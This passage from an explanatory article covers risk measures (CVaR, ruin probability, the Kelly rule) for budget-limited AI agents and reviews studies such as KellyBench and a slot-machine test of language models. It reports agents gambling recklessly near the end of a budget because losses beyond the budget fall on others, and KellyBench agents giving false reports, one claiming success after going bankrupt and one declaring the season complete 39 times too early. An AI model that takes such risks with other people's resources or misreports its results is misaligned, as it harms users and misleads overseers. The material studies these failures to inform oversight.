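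The problem is worse if CVaR is also the agent's objective, because the agent then learns only from its worst episodes. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses this "blindness to success". If the agent discovers a better strategy, it ignores the successful episodes because they are not among the worst, and it can get stuck with a poor policy. The proposed remedy makes the agent less risk-averse early in training and simulates dangerous conditions more often than they naturally occur. In three test domains, agents trained this way learned faster than with the standard method and had a better average return as well as a better CVaR. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a term for the VaR, which the agent can learn from every episode.

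### Limiting the worst time steps

Two studies from October 2025 use CVaR in quite different ways. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, work with a family of risk measures of the form

$$\min_t\big\{t + E[g(Z-t)]\big\},$$

where the user chooses the function $g$. If $g(x)=x^+/(1-\alpha)$, the result is CVaR. They apply the measure to single time steps instead of the total over an episode. A limit on a robot's speed, for example, applies to the average speed over its fastest 30% of steps, with less weight on later steps. This allows any standard training program to do most of the work, because the limit becomes a change to the reward at each step.

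The researchers tested the method on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with small random disturbances to every action. For navigation, they compared it with ordinary PPO, which ignores the limit:

| Task | Training steps | Cost with PPO | Cost with the limit | Reward with PPO | Reward with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 5 million | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 5 million | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
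| Goal | 10 million | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 5 million | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The agents stopped violating the limit, but in the Button task this reduced the reward by almost 90%. The results do not show that a CVaR limit works better than an expected-cost limit. In the navigation tasks, each step has a cost of 0 or 1 and the limit was zero, so either kind of limit would forbid every violation. The figures are also averages over only ten episodes, and ten episodes without a violation are compatible with a 26% chance of a violation in each.

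Tests with four moving robots are more informative about CVaR because speed varies continuously. The learned threshold settled at the speed the robots exceeded in about 30% of steps, as the theory predicts. Lee and colleagues chose 30% because a smaller share would make the problem harder to solve. They acknowledge that the method needs more computation than an expected-cost limit, because each update of the multiplier and threshold requires a nearly optimal policy.

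A limit on single steps can miss losses that happen together. In the earlier refund example, one agent erred independently in 1% of cases, and the other got every case wrong in one week out of a hundred. If each case is a step, both have a 1% chance of losing \$40 at any step, so their CVaR per step is the same. An operator worried about ruin needs a limit on losses over the whole episode.

### Pricing reinsurance with ClauseLens

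*ClauseLens* (Dong and Finlay, 2025) trains an agent to propose terms for reinsurance contracts, such as the share of losses that the reinsurer will pay. The agent's objective is CVaR, defined here as its average return over the worst 10% of episodes, so a higher CVaR is better. Each batch has 512 episodes, so only about 51 contribute to the CVaR part of the gradient. The limits apply to expected violations of capital and pricing rules.

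Before each quote, the system searches 6,600 legal and contractual clauses and gives the agent the relevant ones. It also blocks quotes that would break them. If Florida law capped the reinsurer's share at 70%, for example, the agent could not offer more. After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers tested each version on 5,000 new requests:

| Version | Average return | CVaR, worst 10% | Quotes that broke a rule |
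|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | 4.7 | −8.4 | 17.2% |
| Agent trained on CVaR, without clauses | 5.3 | −6.8 | 9.4% |
| Agent with clauses | 5.2 | −5.1 | 5.7% |
| Agent with clauses and written explanations | 5.1 | −4.9 | 4.6% |

Dong and Finlay report a 27.9% improvement in CVaR and a 51% reduction in violations over a baseline agent that already maximises CVaR. The improvement therefore comes mainly from the legal clauses, and the study has no agent trained on average return that would show what CVaR itself contributes. Violations fell from 5.7% to 4.6% when the researchers added the explanation module, which is only supposed to justify quotes, so some of the smaller differences may be chance variation between training runs.

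The simulator treats each request as a separate episode and draws catastrophes independently. Unlike Hurricane Andrew, a simulated hurricane therefore never causes claims on many contracts at once. The reported CVaR applies to single contracts rather than the whole portfolio, so a reinsurer could not use it to set its capital.

### A plan abandoned halfway

Another problem with CVaR is that it can be time-inconsistent when an agent makes several decisions in a row. A plan that has the best CVaR at the start may no longer have the best CVaR later, even if nothing unexpected happens.

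*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example in which an agent maximises its average result over the worst 10% of outcomes. Its first action has a 90% chance of earning 2. Otherwise, the agent then chooses between a guaranteed 0 and a gamble with a 90% chance of earning 1 and a 10% chance of losing 2.

At the start, the worst 10% of outcomes are exactly those in which the agent reaches the second decision. If it plans to gamble there, its CVaR is

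$$\frac{0.09\times 1 + 0.01\times(-2)}{0.1} = 0.7 .$$

At the start, the agent's CVaR is 0.7 if it plans to gamble and 0 if it plans to accept the certain 0, so it should plan to gamble. But once it reaches the second decision, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes are all losses of 2. The gamble's CVaR is now −2, compared with 0 for the safe option, so the agent abandons its plan. An agent that always reconsiders in this way has a CVaR of 0 at the start instead of 0.7.

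An operator's checks can cause the same problem. Suppose the operator requires a CVaR of at least 0. The plan to gamble passes this test before the agent starts. If the operator repeats the test at the second decision, the plan fails, although the agent has done what the operator approved.

### Nested risk measures and a threshold in the state

A nested risk measure avoids the inconsistency by working backwards. It calculates the CVaR of the last step, treats the result as an ordinary reward for the step before, calculates the CVaR again, and continues to the start. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) gives the formula, without discounting, as

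$$\mathrm{CVaR}\big[R_0 + \mathrm{CVaR}[R_1 + \mathrm{CVaR}[R_2 + \dots]]\big].$$

The agent's later decisions then always agree with its original plan, but the caution accumulates from step to step. Gagne and Dayan add to their example a loss of 5, which an agent that starts with the risky action would suffer about once in 10,000 times. The nested agent instead accepts a guaranteed loss of 4, because at every stage the worst 10% of outcomes consists entirely of the branch that leads towards the loss of 5.

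The effect can be large even for routine risks. If an agent has an independent 5% chance of losing \$1 at each of 100 steps, its expected loss is \$5, and its average loss over the worst 5% of episodes is about \$10. The nested CVaR at the same level is \$100, as if the agent lost a dollar at every step. The nested measure is also hard to interpret, because its value can depend on the order in which rewards arrive, as *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out.

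Another remedy keeps the original CVaR and adds the threshold to the agent's state. The agent starts with the threshold $\nu$ and subtracts each cost as it occurs. At the end, it incurs a penalty proportional to any excess of total cost over $\nu$. For a fixed $\nu$, this is an ordinary expected-cost problem, so the agent has no reason to change its plan. In Gagne and Dayan's example, which counts rewards instead of costs, a suitable threshold is 1. At the second decision, the safe option falls short of the threshold by 1, while the gamble falls short by 0.3 on average, so the agent gambles, as planned.

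Chow and colleagues use this method in the version of their algorithm that learns after every step. But the running total can take any value, so the program has many more states to learn about. Some researchers have instead tracked the risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. In the example, the agent would start with the worst 10% of outcomes and switch to the average of all outcomes at the second decision, because every outcome there was already among the worst 10%.

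Tracking the risk level works in this example but can fail when a program uses it to search for the best policy. Godbout and Durand (2025) explain why in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. The program divides the risk among the possible next states and chooses actions to suit that division, but the resulting policy may do worst under a different division. The calculated CVaR can then be better than the true one. They also prove that in some problems, no single policy of this kind is best for every starting risk level. They recommend training a separate policy for each level an operator wants to use.

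An agent that follows a consistent plan can still behave in ways that look alarming. Gagne and Dayan simulate an agent on a grid above a lava pit. The agent gains 3 for reaching the goal on the right, loses 2 for leaving on the left, and loses 15 for falling into the pit. Moving right doubles the risk of slipping downwards. With CVaR over the worst 18% of outcomes, the agent that keeps to its original plan heads for the goal even from the row next to the pit, where a newly started agent would leave. The agent that reconsiders at every step turns back after slipping, and the agent using nested CVaR leaves immediately.

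This is because, under the threshold method, every further dollar adds the same amount to the penalty once an agent's costs have passed $\nu$. The agent therefore minimises its expected further losses and its ordinary cost. It no longer gives extra weight to a very large loss, even though it has already had bad luck.

Shapiro and Li note that the average and the worst case are the only coherent risk measures that depend solely on the distribution of outcomes and equal their own step-by-step versions. They also show how to construct later risk measures under which almost any reasonable plan counts as consistent. Time consistency alone is therefore a weak recommendation, and the operator still has to decide which risk matters.

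### From CVaR to ruin

Like any measure of the final total, CVaR can miss an earlier ruin. If the shop had its \$60,000 accident in the fifth week but could keep operating and had no other accidents, it would have \$38,000 after 60 weeks. Its net loss would be \$12,000, well within its capital, even though it had been ruined more than a year earlier.

The operator can fix this by limiting the largest net loss at any time up to the horizon:

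$$M = \max_{0\le t\le T}\big(S(t)-ct\big).$$

Ruin happens exactly when $M$ exceeds $u$. VaR is never higher than CVaR, so if $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(M)\le u$, then the VaR of $M$ is also at most $u$. $M$ therefore stays within the capital with a probability of at least $\alpha$, and

$$\psi(u,T)\le 1-\alpha .$$

To train an agent under this limit, the developer can define the cost of each step as the increase, if any, in the largest net loss so far. These costs add up to $M$, so Chow and colleagues' method applies. The state must include both the current net loss and its previous maximum.

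For a ruin probability of 0.5%, this requires a level of 99.5%, at which very few episodes contribute to the limit. The developer can include more episodes by choosing a stricter limit $d$ below $u$. Within the worst $1-\alpha$ of episodes, $M$ averages at most $d$, so by Markov's inequality no more than a fraction $d/u$ of those episodes can end in ruin. This gives

$$\psi(u,T)\le(1-\alpha)\,\frac{d}{u}.$$

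With \$50,000 of capital, each of the following limits keeps the ruin probability within 0.5%:

| Episodes included in the average | Limit on the average of $M$ |
|---|---|
| All | \$250 |
| Worst 5% | \$5,000 |
| Worst 1% | \$25,000 |
| Worst 0.5% | \$50,000 |

Each limit is less strict than the one above it but leaves fewer episodes to learn from. Even the last one has an advantage over training on ruin directly, because a large set of episodes always has a worst 0.5%, whether or not any ended in ruin. The program can therefore learn from near misses.

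The CVaR limit requires more capital than a ruin limit. In the classical example with exponential claims and an unlimited horizon, capital of 25.4 average claims keeps the ruin probability at 0.5%. The CVaR of $M$ at 99.5% is 30.4, so the insurer would need a fifth more capital, which would lower its ruin probability to about 0.18%. With Pareto claims over a horizon of 100 claims, the single-jump estimate of the required capital rises from about 130 to 270. With Pareto claims over an unlimited horizon, the CVaR is infinite, so no amount of capital would satisfy the limit.

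In return, the CVaR limit restricts the size of losses beyond the capital, which a ruin limit does not. If the CVaR of $M$ at 99.5% is at most \$50,000, the expected excess of $M$ over the capital, counted as zero in episodes without ruin, is at most 0.5% of \$50,000, or \$250.

The same sensitivity makes CVaR harder to estimate. Shapiro and Li prove that an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can change CVaR by any amount. Suppose the first table omits a one-in-10,000 chance of losing \$100 million in a month. Including it would raise the CVaR at 95% from \$18,200 to about \$218,000. The VaR would stay at \$1,000, and the chance of losing more than \$50,000 in a month would rise only from 1% to 1.01%. Some researchers consider this sensitivity an advantage because it takes large losses into account, but it helps only an operator who knows that the loss is possible.

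Ruin probability does not entirely avoid the problem of time consistency either. If the agent's state includes the surplus, a plan that minimises the ruin probability remains the best one later, because this probability is an expected cost. But a plan that meets a fixed percentage limit at the start can exceed it later. In the earlier example of moving two databases, using the fast method both times has a ruin probability of 1% at the start, but 10% after a failed first move. An operator who sets a limit must therefore specify whether it applies only at the start or again after every loss.

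### Choosing between the two limits

Ruin probability is the better limit when the harm comes from crossing a threshold and doesn't depend on how far past it the agent goes. An agent with a prepaid \$500 allowance cannot spend more than that, so the operator only needs to know how likely the agent is to run out. Chow and colleagues similarly recommend limiting a probability when there is a clear failure state, such as a robot's collision with an obstacle. Ruin probability is also more practical when the operator can estimate how often very large losses happen but not how large they would be.

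CVaR is a better constraint than ruin probability when losses beyond the capital fall on other people and the size of those losses matters. If an agent can expose customer records, an accident that affects 5 million people is much worse than one that affects 5,000, even if either would bankrupt the shop. The operator can make the CVaR easier to estimate by capping the number of records the agent can reach, since the largest possible loss is then known.

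## Agents whose task ends when their budget runs out

A developer can build a limit on expected cost or CVaR into an agent's training. An operator who buys a finished agent usually can't, but can give it a budget and shut it down when the budget runs out. This looks like the simplest way to enforce a ruin limit, but it also changes the agent's incentives, because losses beyond the budget don't affect an agent that stops at zero.

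### The survival bandit

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with random rewards. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analyse a version called the survival bandit, in which the agent has to stop when its budget runs out. Each reward $R_t$ is also an amount gained or lost, so the budget $b_t$ follows

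$$b_t = b_{t-1} + \max(-b_{t-1},\, R_t).$$

This is the surplus process with one difference, which is that the budget cannot fall below zero. If an agent with a budget of 10 causes a loss of 100, its budget falls by only 10, and someone else bears the other 90. The agent therefore maximises the expected sum of "clipped" rewards, $\tilde R = \max(-b, R)$. With a budget of $b$ at step $t$, the value of following a policy that chooses action $a$ is

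$$v_t(b) = E\big[\max(-b, R_a)\big] + \sum_{b'>0} P(b'\mid b,a)\,v_{t+1}(b').$$

The first term is the effect of limited liability, which favours risky actions because losses are cut off at the budget. The second is the effect of survival, which favours safe actions because future rewards count only if some budget remains. Ruin is an absorbing state, as in the constrained problem above, but no constraint limits its probability. The agent avoids ruin only to the extent that the rewards it would miss outweigh the gain from gambling.

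Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate this with an AI assistant. Its budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user ends the conversation when that reaches zero. A satisfied user adds 10, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extreme one that goes into great depth:

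| Action | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Expected reward with a budget of 10 and one step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With a budget of 10, the assistant loses the same amount from either bad outcome, and the extreme answer is less likely to lead to one. The assistant therefore picks the extreme answer, which can do the most harm. With one step left, it makes this choice at any budget below 50.

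The difference between the last two columns is the expected deficit at ruin. The extreme answer leaves a deficit of 90 with a probability of 5%, which adds 4.5 to its score, and the moderate answer leaves a deficit of 10 with a probability of 10%, which adds 1. This is true over any number of steps:

$$E\Big[\sum_t \tilde R_t\Big] = E\Big[\sum_{t\le\tau} R_t\Big] + E\big[D\,\mathbf{1}_{\{\tau\le T\}}\big],$$

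where $\tau$ is the time of ruin and $D$ the deficit. The last term is the Gerber–Shiu function with the deficit as its penalty, over a finite horizon. An insurer's regulator would want this number to be small, but an agent with limited liability counts it as a gain.

### Cautious, neutral and reckless agents

An agent with a large enough budget is risk-neutral, meaning it picks the action with the highest ordinary expected reward. If no single loss can exceed 100, a budget of 100 for every remaining step is certainly enough, because ruin is impossible before the last step and no loss exceeds the remaining budget.

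With a small budget and a long time left, the agent becomes cautious. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that it chooses the action with the best chance of surviving the next step if

$$\beta \ge \frac{\varepsilon + \bar v - \underline v}{\bar v}.$$

Here $\beta$ is that action's advantage in survival probability, $\varepsilon$ is the immediate reward it gives up, and $\bar v$ and $\underline v$ are the highest and lowest values of the future across possible budgets. A longer horizon makes $\bar v$ larger, while the numerator usually grows more slowly, so even a small advantage in survival is enough when the horizon is long enough.

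In the assistant example, each later step is worth about 7. One extreme answer has a 95% chance of adding 10 to the budget and a 5% chance of ending the conversation. Asking for detail is safe, but it takes ten steps to add 10, and the nine extra steps could have earned about 63. With 100 steps left, the 5% risk means an expected loss of about 35 in future rewards, so the extreme answer is better. With 200 steps left, the expected loss is about 70, so asking is better. This rough estimate fits the computed solution, in which the assistant stops choosing the extreme answer once the number of steps left passes a point somewhere between 100 and 200.

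When the agent has a small budget and little time left, it picks the action with the highest expected gain and ignores how bad the losses could be.

| | Little time left | Much time left |
|---|---|---|
| Small budget | Reckless | Cautious |
| Large budget | Neutral | Neutral |

Caution can also mean giving up reward. An assistant with an impatient user and a long conversation ahead would ask for more detail about ten times in a row, although a moderate answer has seven times the expected reward. The researchers found the same pattern of early caution and late recklessness in a randomly generated problem with ten actions. Their theory assumes that the agent knows all the probabilities and plans perfectly, which no real agent does.

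### Why a larger penalty may not help

An operator might try to discourage the extreme answer by counting a very dissatisfied user as −1,000 instead of −100. This would lower the answer's ordinary expected reward from 4.5 to −40.5. But with a budget of 10 and one step left, the assistant could lose at most 10, so the answer would still score 9 and the assistant would still choose it.

Rewarding a harmless outcome can work better. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an operator can always steer the agent away from a harmful action if another action shares none of its possible outcomes. In the example, asking for detail always leads to a neutral user and the extreme answer never does, so a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral user would make the assistant ask. The operator would avoid the disaster but get a vague question instead of the useful moderate answer.

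To get the moderate answer at this budget, the operator would have to count a dissatisfied user as a gain. The moderate answer would then score slightly more than 9. Few operators would want to reward an agent for dissatisfying users, but doing so would prevent the worst outcome, which the researchers write would be impossible to prevent if the assistant could not ask for detail.

Penalties fail only if the reward is clipped along with the budget. A developer who controls the training could subtract the whole loss, including any part beyond the budget, before the episode ends. The extreme answer would then score 4.5 at any budget, and the moderate one 7. But the developer would have to measure the whole loss by then, which is difficult if complaints arrive weeks later. This also doesn't help an operator who only gives a finished language model a budget and a written goal, since the model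 may treat losses beyond the budget as irrelevant.

The operator can also lengthen the horizon, so that the agent has more to lose from ruin. The horizon must be extended further when the safe action improves the chance of survival only slightly. But any fixed horizon has a last step, after which the agent has no future rewards to lose. It would be safer for the agent to have no known end date. The operator could, for example, carry the remaining budget over to the next month instead of resetting it.

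### Two coins

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested whether language models notice their limited liability. In their game, a player starts with \$1. A silver coin always pays \$1, while a gold coin is equally likely to win or lose \$10. The game ends early if the player runs out of money.

Flipping the gold coin gains nothing on average, so a player who had to pay all debts would always choose silver. But if the player's balance can't fall below zero, the best plan for three rounds starts with gold. After a win, the player has \$11 and flips gold again. In the last round, the player chooses silver with \$21 and gold with \$1.

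| Plan for three rounds | Ruin probability | Expected final money if losses stop at zero | Expected final money after debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver every time | 0 | \$4.00 | \$4.00 |
| Best plan with limited liability | 62.5% | \$6.88 | \$1.25 |

With ten rounds, the player has more to lose from an early exit, and silver is the better first choice.

The researchers asked three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for their first choice. All three chose gold when the game had three rounds and they were told to think as long as necessary. They chose silver when asked for a quick, intuitive answer or when the game had ten rounds. Two models without extended reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose silver in both versions of the game.

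This suggests that better reasoning can make an agent more willing to gamble with other people's money. The researchers present the test as qualitative, and it is weak evidence. The prompt does not specify who pays the missing \$9 after a loss, so the models may have read the rules differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer mentions a careful calculation but does not show one. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro subtracted the full \$10 for a loss in the last round, although in its three-round calculation it had not let the balance fall below zero. It therefore reached the right choice without weighing limited liability against survival.

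### Shutdown as a ruin limit

The online shop's owner could run into this problem by resetting the agent's budget every month. Suppose that the agent has \$2,000 left on the last day and has to move a customer database. A careful method saves \$400. A shortcut saves \$1,000 but has a 5% chance of causing a \$60,000 loss instead. For the owner, the shortcut is worth

$$0.95\times1{,}000-0.05\times60{,}000=-\$2{,}050.$$

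An agent that cannot lose more than \$2,000 values the shortcut at \$850 and so prefers it to the careful method. With the full \$50,000 budget, the same agent would value the shortcut at −\$1,550 and reject it. The shutdown rule prevents further losses after ruin, but it does not limit the loss that causes ruin, and it encourages the agent to gamble when its capital is nearly gone.

A shared reset date would also make agents' failures correlated. If a hundred shops used similar agents and reset their budgets at the end of each month, every agent with little money left would have a reason to gamble on the same day. An estimate of ruin probability based on mid-month behaviour would not include this risk.

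The incentive disappears if no permitted action can cause a loss larger than the remaining budget. The deficit is then always zero, so clipped and actual rewards are the same. The owner could enforce this with a program outside the agent that checks the largest possible loss before each action. The agent would lose access to the database long before its budget ran out, and would have to hand work on it to a person.

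### The Kelly rule

Another way to discourage an agent from gambling when its budget is near zero is to change what it maximises. In 1956, John Kelly showed that a gambler who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth at each bet grows that wealth fastest in the long run. The logarithm tends to minus infinity as wealth approaches zero, so such a gambler never stakes everything on a bet that could lose.

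Suppose a bet wins with probability $p$ and pays a profit of $r$ for each unit staked. A gambler who stakes a fraction $f$ of current wealth has an expected growth rate of

$$p\ln(1+rf)+(1-p)\ln(1-f).$$

The growth rate is highest at

$$f^*=\frac{rp-(1-p)}{r}.$$

For a bet with a 55% chance of doubling the stake, $r$ is 1 and the Kelly stake is 10% of wealth:

| Share of wealth staked | Average gain per bet | Long-run growth per bet |
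|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.50% |
| 20% | 2% | −0.01% |
| 50% | 5% | −8.5% |

The average gain rises with the stake, but more of it comes from a few very lucky runs. A gambler who always stakes half their money will almost certainly lose nearly all of it in the long run, even though every bet is favourable.

The formula depends on an accurate estimate of $p$. If the true chance of winning is 50%, a gambler who believes it is 55% and stakes 10% loses about 0.5% of wealth per bet. Professional gamblers therefore often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, such as a quarter. If the formula gives zero or a negative number, the right stake is zero.

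### A football season in KellyBench

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can manage their money over a long series of bets. Each agent started with £220 and bet on the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League, which had 120 matchdays. It received past results, player statistics and bookmakers' odds, and could write programs to forecast matches. Its score was the growth in the logarithm of its money, so the Kelly rule was the ideal strategy for an agent with accurate forecasts.

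The odds included a bookmaker's margin of 5.3%, so a bettor with no special insight would lose about 5% of every stake on average. To prevent agents from declining the task, the rules required at least one bet on each matchday, but the bet could be as small as a penny. An agent that bet a penny every time would have risked £1.20 in total and lost at most 0.5% of its money.

Grady and colleagues ran each of five models five times:

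| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 |

Six of the 25 runs ended in bankruptcy and only three made a profit. Every model did worse on average than the penny bettor. One GPT-5.4 agent switched to penny bets for 60% of matchdays after it found that its forecasts were no better than the bookmakers' odds.

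Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but in nine of the 25 runs the agent used no Kelly rule or other systematic method when it placed bets. In seven, it wrote a program to calculate Kelly stakes and then never used it. One Kimi K2.5 agent wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount but repeatedly misformatted its commands, and one faulty command then put 98% of its money on one match. A Gemini 3.1 Pro agent calculated its stakes from a fixed sum of £200 instead of the money it had.

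An operator who read only the agents' plans would therefore have misjudged the risk. Some of the agents' reports were also unreliable. A bankrupt Gemini agent said its result had "successfully met the system's objective", and a Kimi agent declared the season complete 39 times before it had ended.

Correct staking did not prevent losses either, if the forecasts were poor. On the first matchday, one Claude Opus 4.6 agent gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the champions. The odds of 8 implied a chance of 12.5%. At those odds, the profit is 7 for each pound staked, and the Kelly formula gives

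$$f^*=\frac{7\times0.401-0.599}{7}\approx 31.5\%.$$

The agent staked about a quarter of that, £17, and added two smaller bets on the same match. It lost all three, a total of £28, or 12.7% of its money. If it had used the bookmaker's probability of 12.5%, the Kelly stake would have been zero.

Under fair odds, a Kelly bettor's money grows only if the bettor's probabilities are closer to the truth than those implied by the odds. On the bets they placed, all five models' forecasts were on average less accurate than the odds, so Kelly staking could have slowed their losses but not made them profitable. The models also made similar errors. In 22 of the 25 runs, for example, the agent had no general method for newly promoted teams. A company that spread its money over all 25 agents would therefore have been much less diversified than it seemed.

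Agents that kept updating their methods had an average return of −11.1%, compared with −70.0% for those that never did. The stronger models also updated more often, so this difference may have other causes. Grady and colleagues wrote a scoring guide for strategies with help from betting experts. About 55% of the runs with the lowest scores went bankrupt, compared with about 8% of those with the highest. The guide gives points for good staking, which partly explains the link between low scores and bankruptcy. When the researchers showed the guide to Claude Opus 4.6, its average return over three runs was −0.7%.

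A person with two years' experience of football modelling took a week to develop a strategy that earned 5.1%. It placed only 39 bets, and its own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money. One season is too short to show small differences in skill between people or between models.

Most of the bankruptcies came from poor forecasts, stakes that were too large, or technical mistakes, so they do not show that agents gamble deliberately when their budget is low. One Kimi agent did ignore its own Kelly calculation and stake everything on its final bet. The survival bandit model predicts such a bet from an agent that maximises expected money, but this single example could equally be a mistake.

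The models in the main comparison date from early 2026, and more capable ones have appeared since. Higher returns from later models may not reflect better judgement, because the season's results are now in the public record that developers use for training. GPT-5.4 already recalled that Manchester City had beaten Burnley 3–0, though it then used a forecasting program as instructed. Grady and colleagues plan to switch to live matches once agents start to do well.

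### Slot machines and the choice of stake

Betting on football can be profitable, so an agent that loses may have made a reasonable attempt. In contrast, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, used a simulated slot machine that loses the player 10% of each stake on average, because it pays three times the stake with a probability of 30%. The player starts with \$100 and can stop at any time. It cannot gain from limited liability, because it bets only money it has. A player that wants the highest expected balance should therefore stop immediately.

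The researchers tested six older models with 32 different prompts. In one version of the game, every bet was \$10. In the other, the model chose a stake between \$5 and \$100, as far as its balance allowed. Each model played 1,600 games of each version:

| Model | Bankrupt with fixed bets | Bankrupt with chosen bets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% |
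| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |

Bankruptcy rose from 0–3.1% with fixed bets to 5–72% when the models chose their bets. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since a player who chooses the bet can lose all \$100 in one round. With \$10 bets, that takes at least ten rounds, and every model played fewer than ten on average.

Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with equal maximum bets. The model either had to bet the maximum or could choose any amount up to it. Averaged over three models, the bankruptcy rate was still 7.3 to 45.3 percentage points higher with chosen bets, depending on the maximum. Some of the fixed-bet games had no bets, since the models often declined large stakes. But Gemini 2.5 Flash played every game in both versions with a \$70 maximum, and went bankrupt in 20% of games with fixed bets and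 62% with chosen ones. Its chosen bets averaged only about \$48, but it played about twice as many rounds when it could choose.

Another experiment on LLaMA 3.1 8B separated the different kinds of freedom:

| Who sets the stake | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| The game sets it at \$70 every round | 2% |
| The model picks it once, up to \$70, and keeps it | 5% |
| The model picks it every round, up to \$70 | 85% |
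| The model picks it every round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

Letting the model choose its stake once and raising the maximum stake each made little difference. The large increase came when the model could change its stake after seeing the result of the previous bet. It then continued for about 16 rounds, whereas with a fixed stake it usually stopped after its first loss.

In a separate comparison, LLaMA also went bankrupt more often when it could revise its stakes (82% of games) than when they were fixed (6%). It placed a bet in only 56 of the 100 fixed-stake games, but even among those, it went bankrupt in only 11%. Gemma 2 9B's bankruptcy rate rose from 1% with fixed stakes to 15% with revisable stakes, but it bet in only 21 fixed-stake games, too few for a reliable comparison.

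In the main experiment, the models also staked a larger share of their balance after losing. When they could choose the bet, that share rose by an average of 58% after one loss. With a fixed \$10 bet, it rose by 10%, only because the balance had shrunk. Under the Kelly rule, a loss at known odds is no reason to stake a larger share of what remains, and in this experiment the Kelly stake is always zero.

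Prompts that gave both the payout and the chance of winning had bankruptcy rates only about 5 to 8 percentage points lower than other prompts with the same number of extra instructions or facts. An explicit instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between fixed and chosen bets in every model that had such a gap.

Letting the models set their own profit targets made bankruptcy more common. In a second game, where they chose among losing investments, the bankruptcy rate was about 36% with such a target and 19% without one. The models often raised their targets during play, so the targets did not get them to stop.

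Lee and colleagues also tried to predict bet sizes from the internal activity of the two models with public weights. The predictions were better than chance but weak, explaining 7% to 27% of the variation in the share of the balance that the models bet. Such predictions could supplement a record of an agent's actions, but an operator could not rely on them to stop a ruinous bet.

### What losing games can show

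A game with negative expected value, such as a slot machine, is a clear test of whether an agent stops when it should. In ruin theory, such a game has a negative loading, so a player who never stops is certain to be ruined. The player has no expected gain to justify the risk. A model that keeps playing after being told to maximise its expected balance has failed to follow that instruction.

The bankruptcy rates do not apply to deployed agents. Most agents do work that is useful on average, so stopping at once would be the wrong policy for them. The models in the slot-machine experiments are also older and less capable than current ones, and the word "casino" in the prompt may encourage them to imitate gamblers. But a casino game is safer than many real tasks because players can lose only the money they bet, whereas the shop's agent can cause a \$60,000 loss with \$2,000 left in its budget.

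An agent's response to a loss is more likely to matter outside the casino. The shop's owner could test this response on a copy of the database by making one repair fail, then letting the agent choose between a backup and a faster, irreversible fix. The owner could repeat the test with different amounts of budget and time left. If the agent chose the irreversible fix more often after a failure or just before a reset, a ruin probability measured under ordinary conditions would be too low. The owner could then require a person to approve any increase in the agent's permitted loss per action, especially after a failure.

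## A reserve charged for every action: the Actuarial Action Interface

An operator can also limit an agent's losses from outside the agent, by checking each action before it happens. The Actuarial Action Interface is a design for a runtime, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. The runtime estimates the risk of each potentially harmful action and permits the action only if the remaining budget can cover a reserve for it. Chen, a researcher in risk management and insurance, set out the theory in May 2026. A companion paper from the same month, *Insuring Every Action*, describes and tests the runtime.

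### The charge for one action

For every risky action, the contract specifies a safe default in advance, which is an action with the same purpose that commits the operator to as little as possible. For example, the agent saves a draft instead of sending an email, or logs a proposed deletion instead of deleting a table. The operator can't choose the default after seeing the charge, so they can't lower the charge by picking a riskier action for comparison.

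The charge for an action $a$ with safe default $a^0$ is

$$c(a) = \rho(L^{a}) - \rho(L^{a^0}).$$

Here $L^a$ is the total loss by the end of the run if the agent takes action $a$ now and then follows a fixed policy, $L^{a^0}$ is the corresponding loss for the safe default, and $\rho$ is a risk measure. If the database has a fault that will cost the shop \$2,000 whatever the agent does, the \$2,000 appears in both terms and cancels. A negative charge counts as zero, so an agent cannot earn budget by being careful.

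Chen mainly uses the entropic risk measure, which is time-consistent:

$$\rho(L) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln E\big[e^{\gamma L}\big].$$

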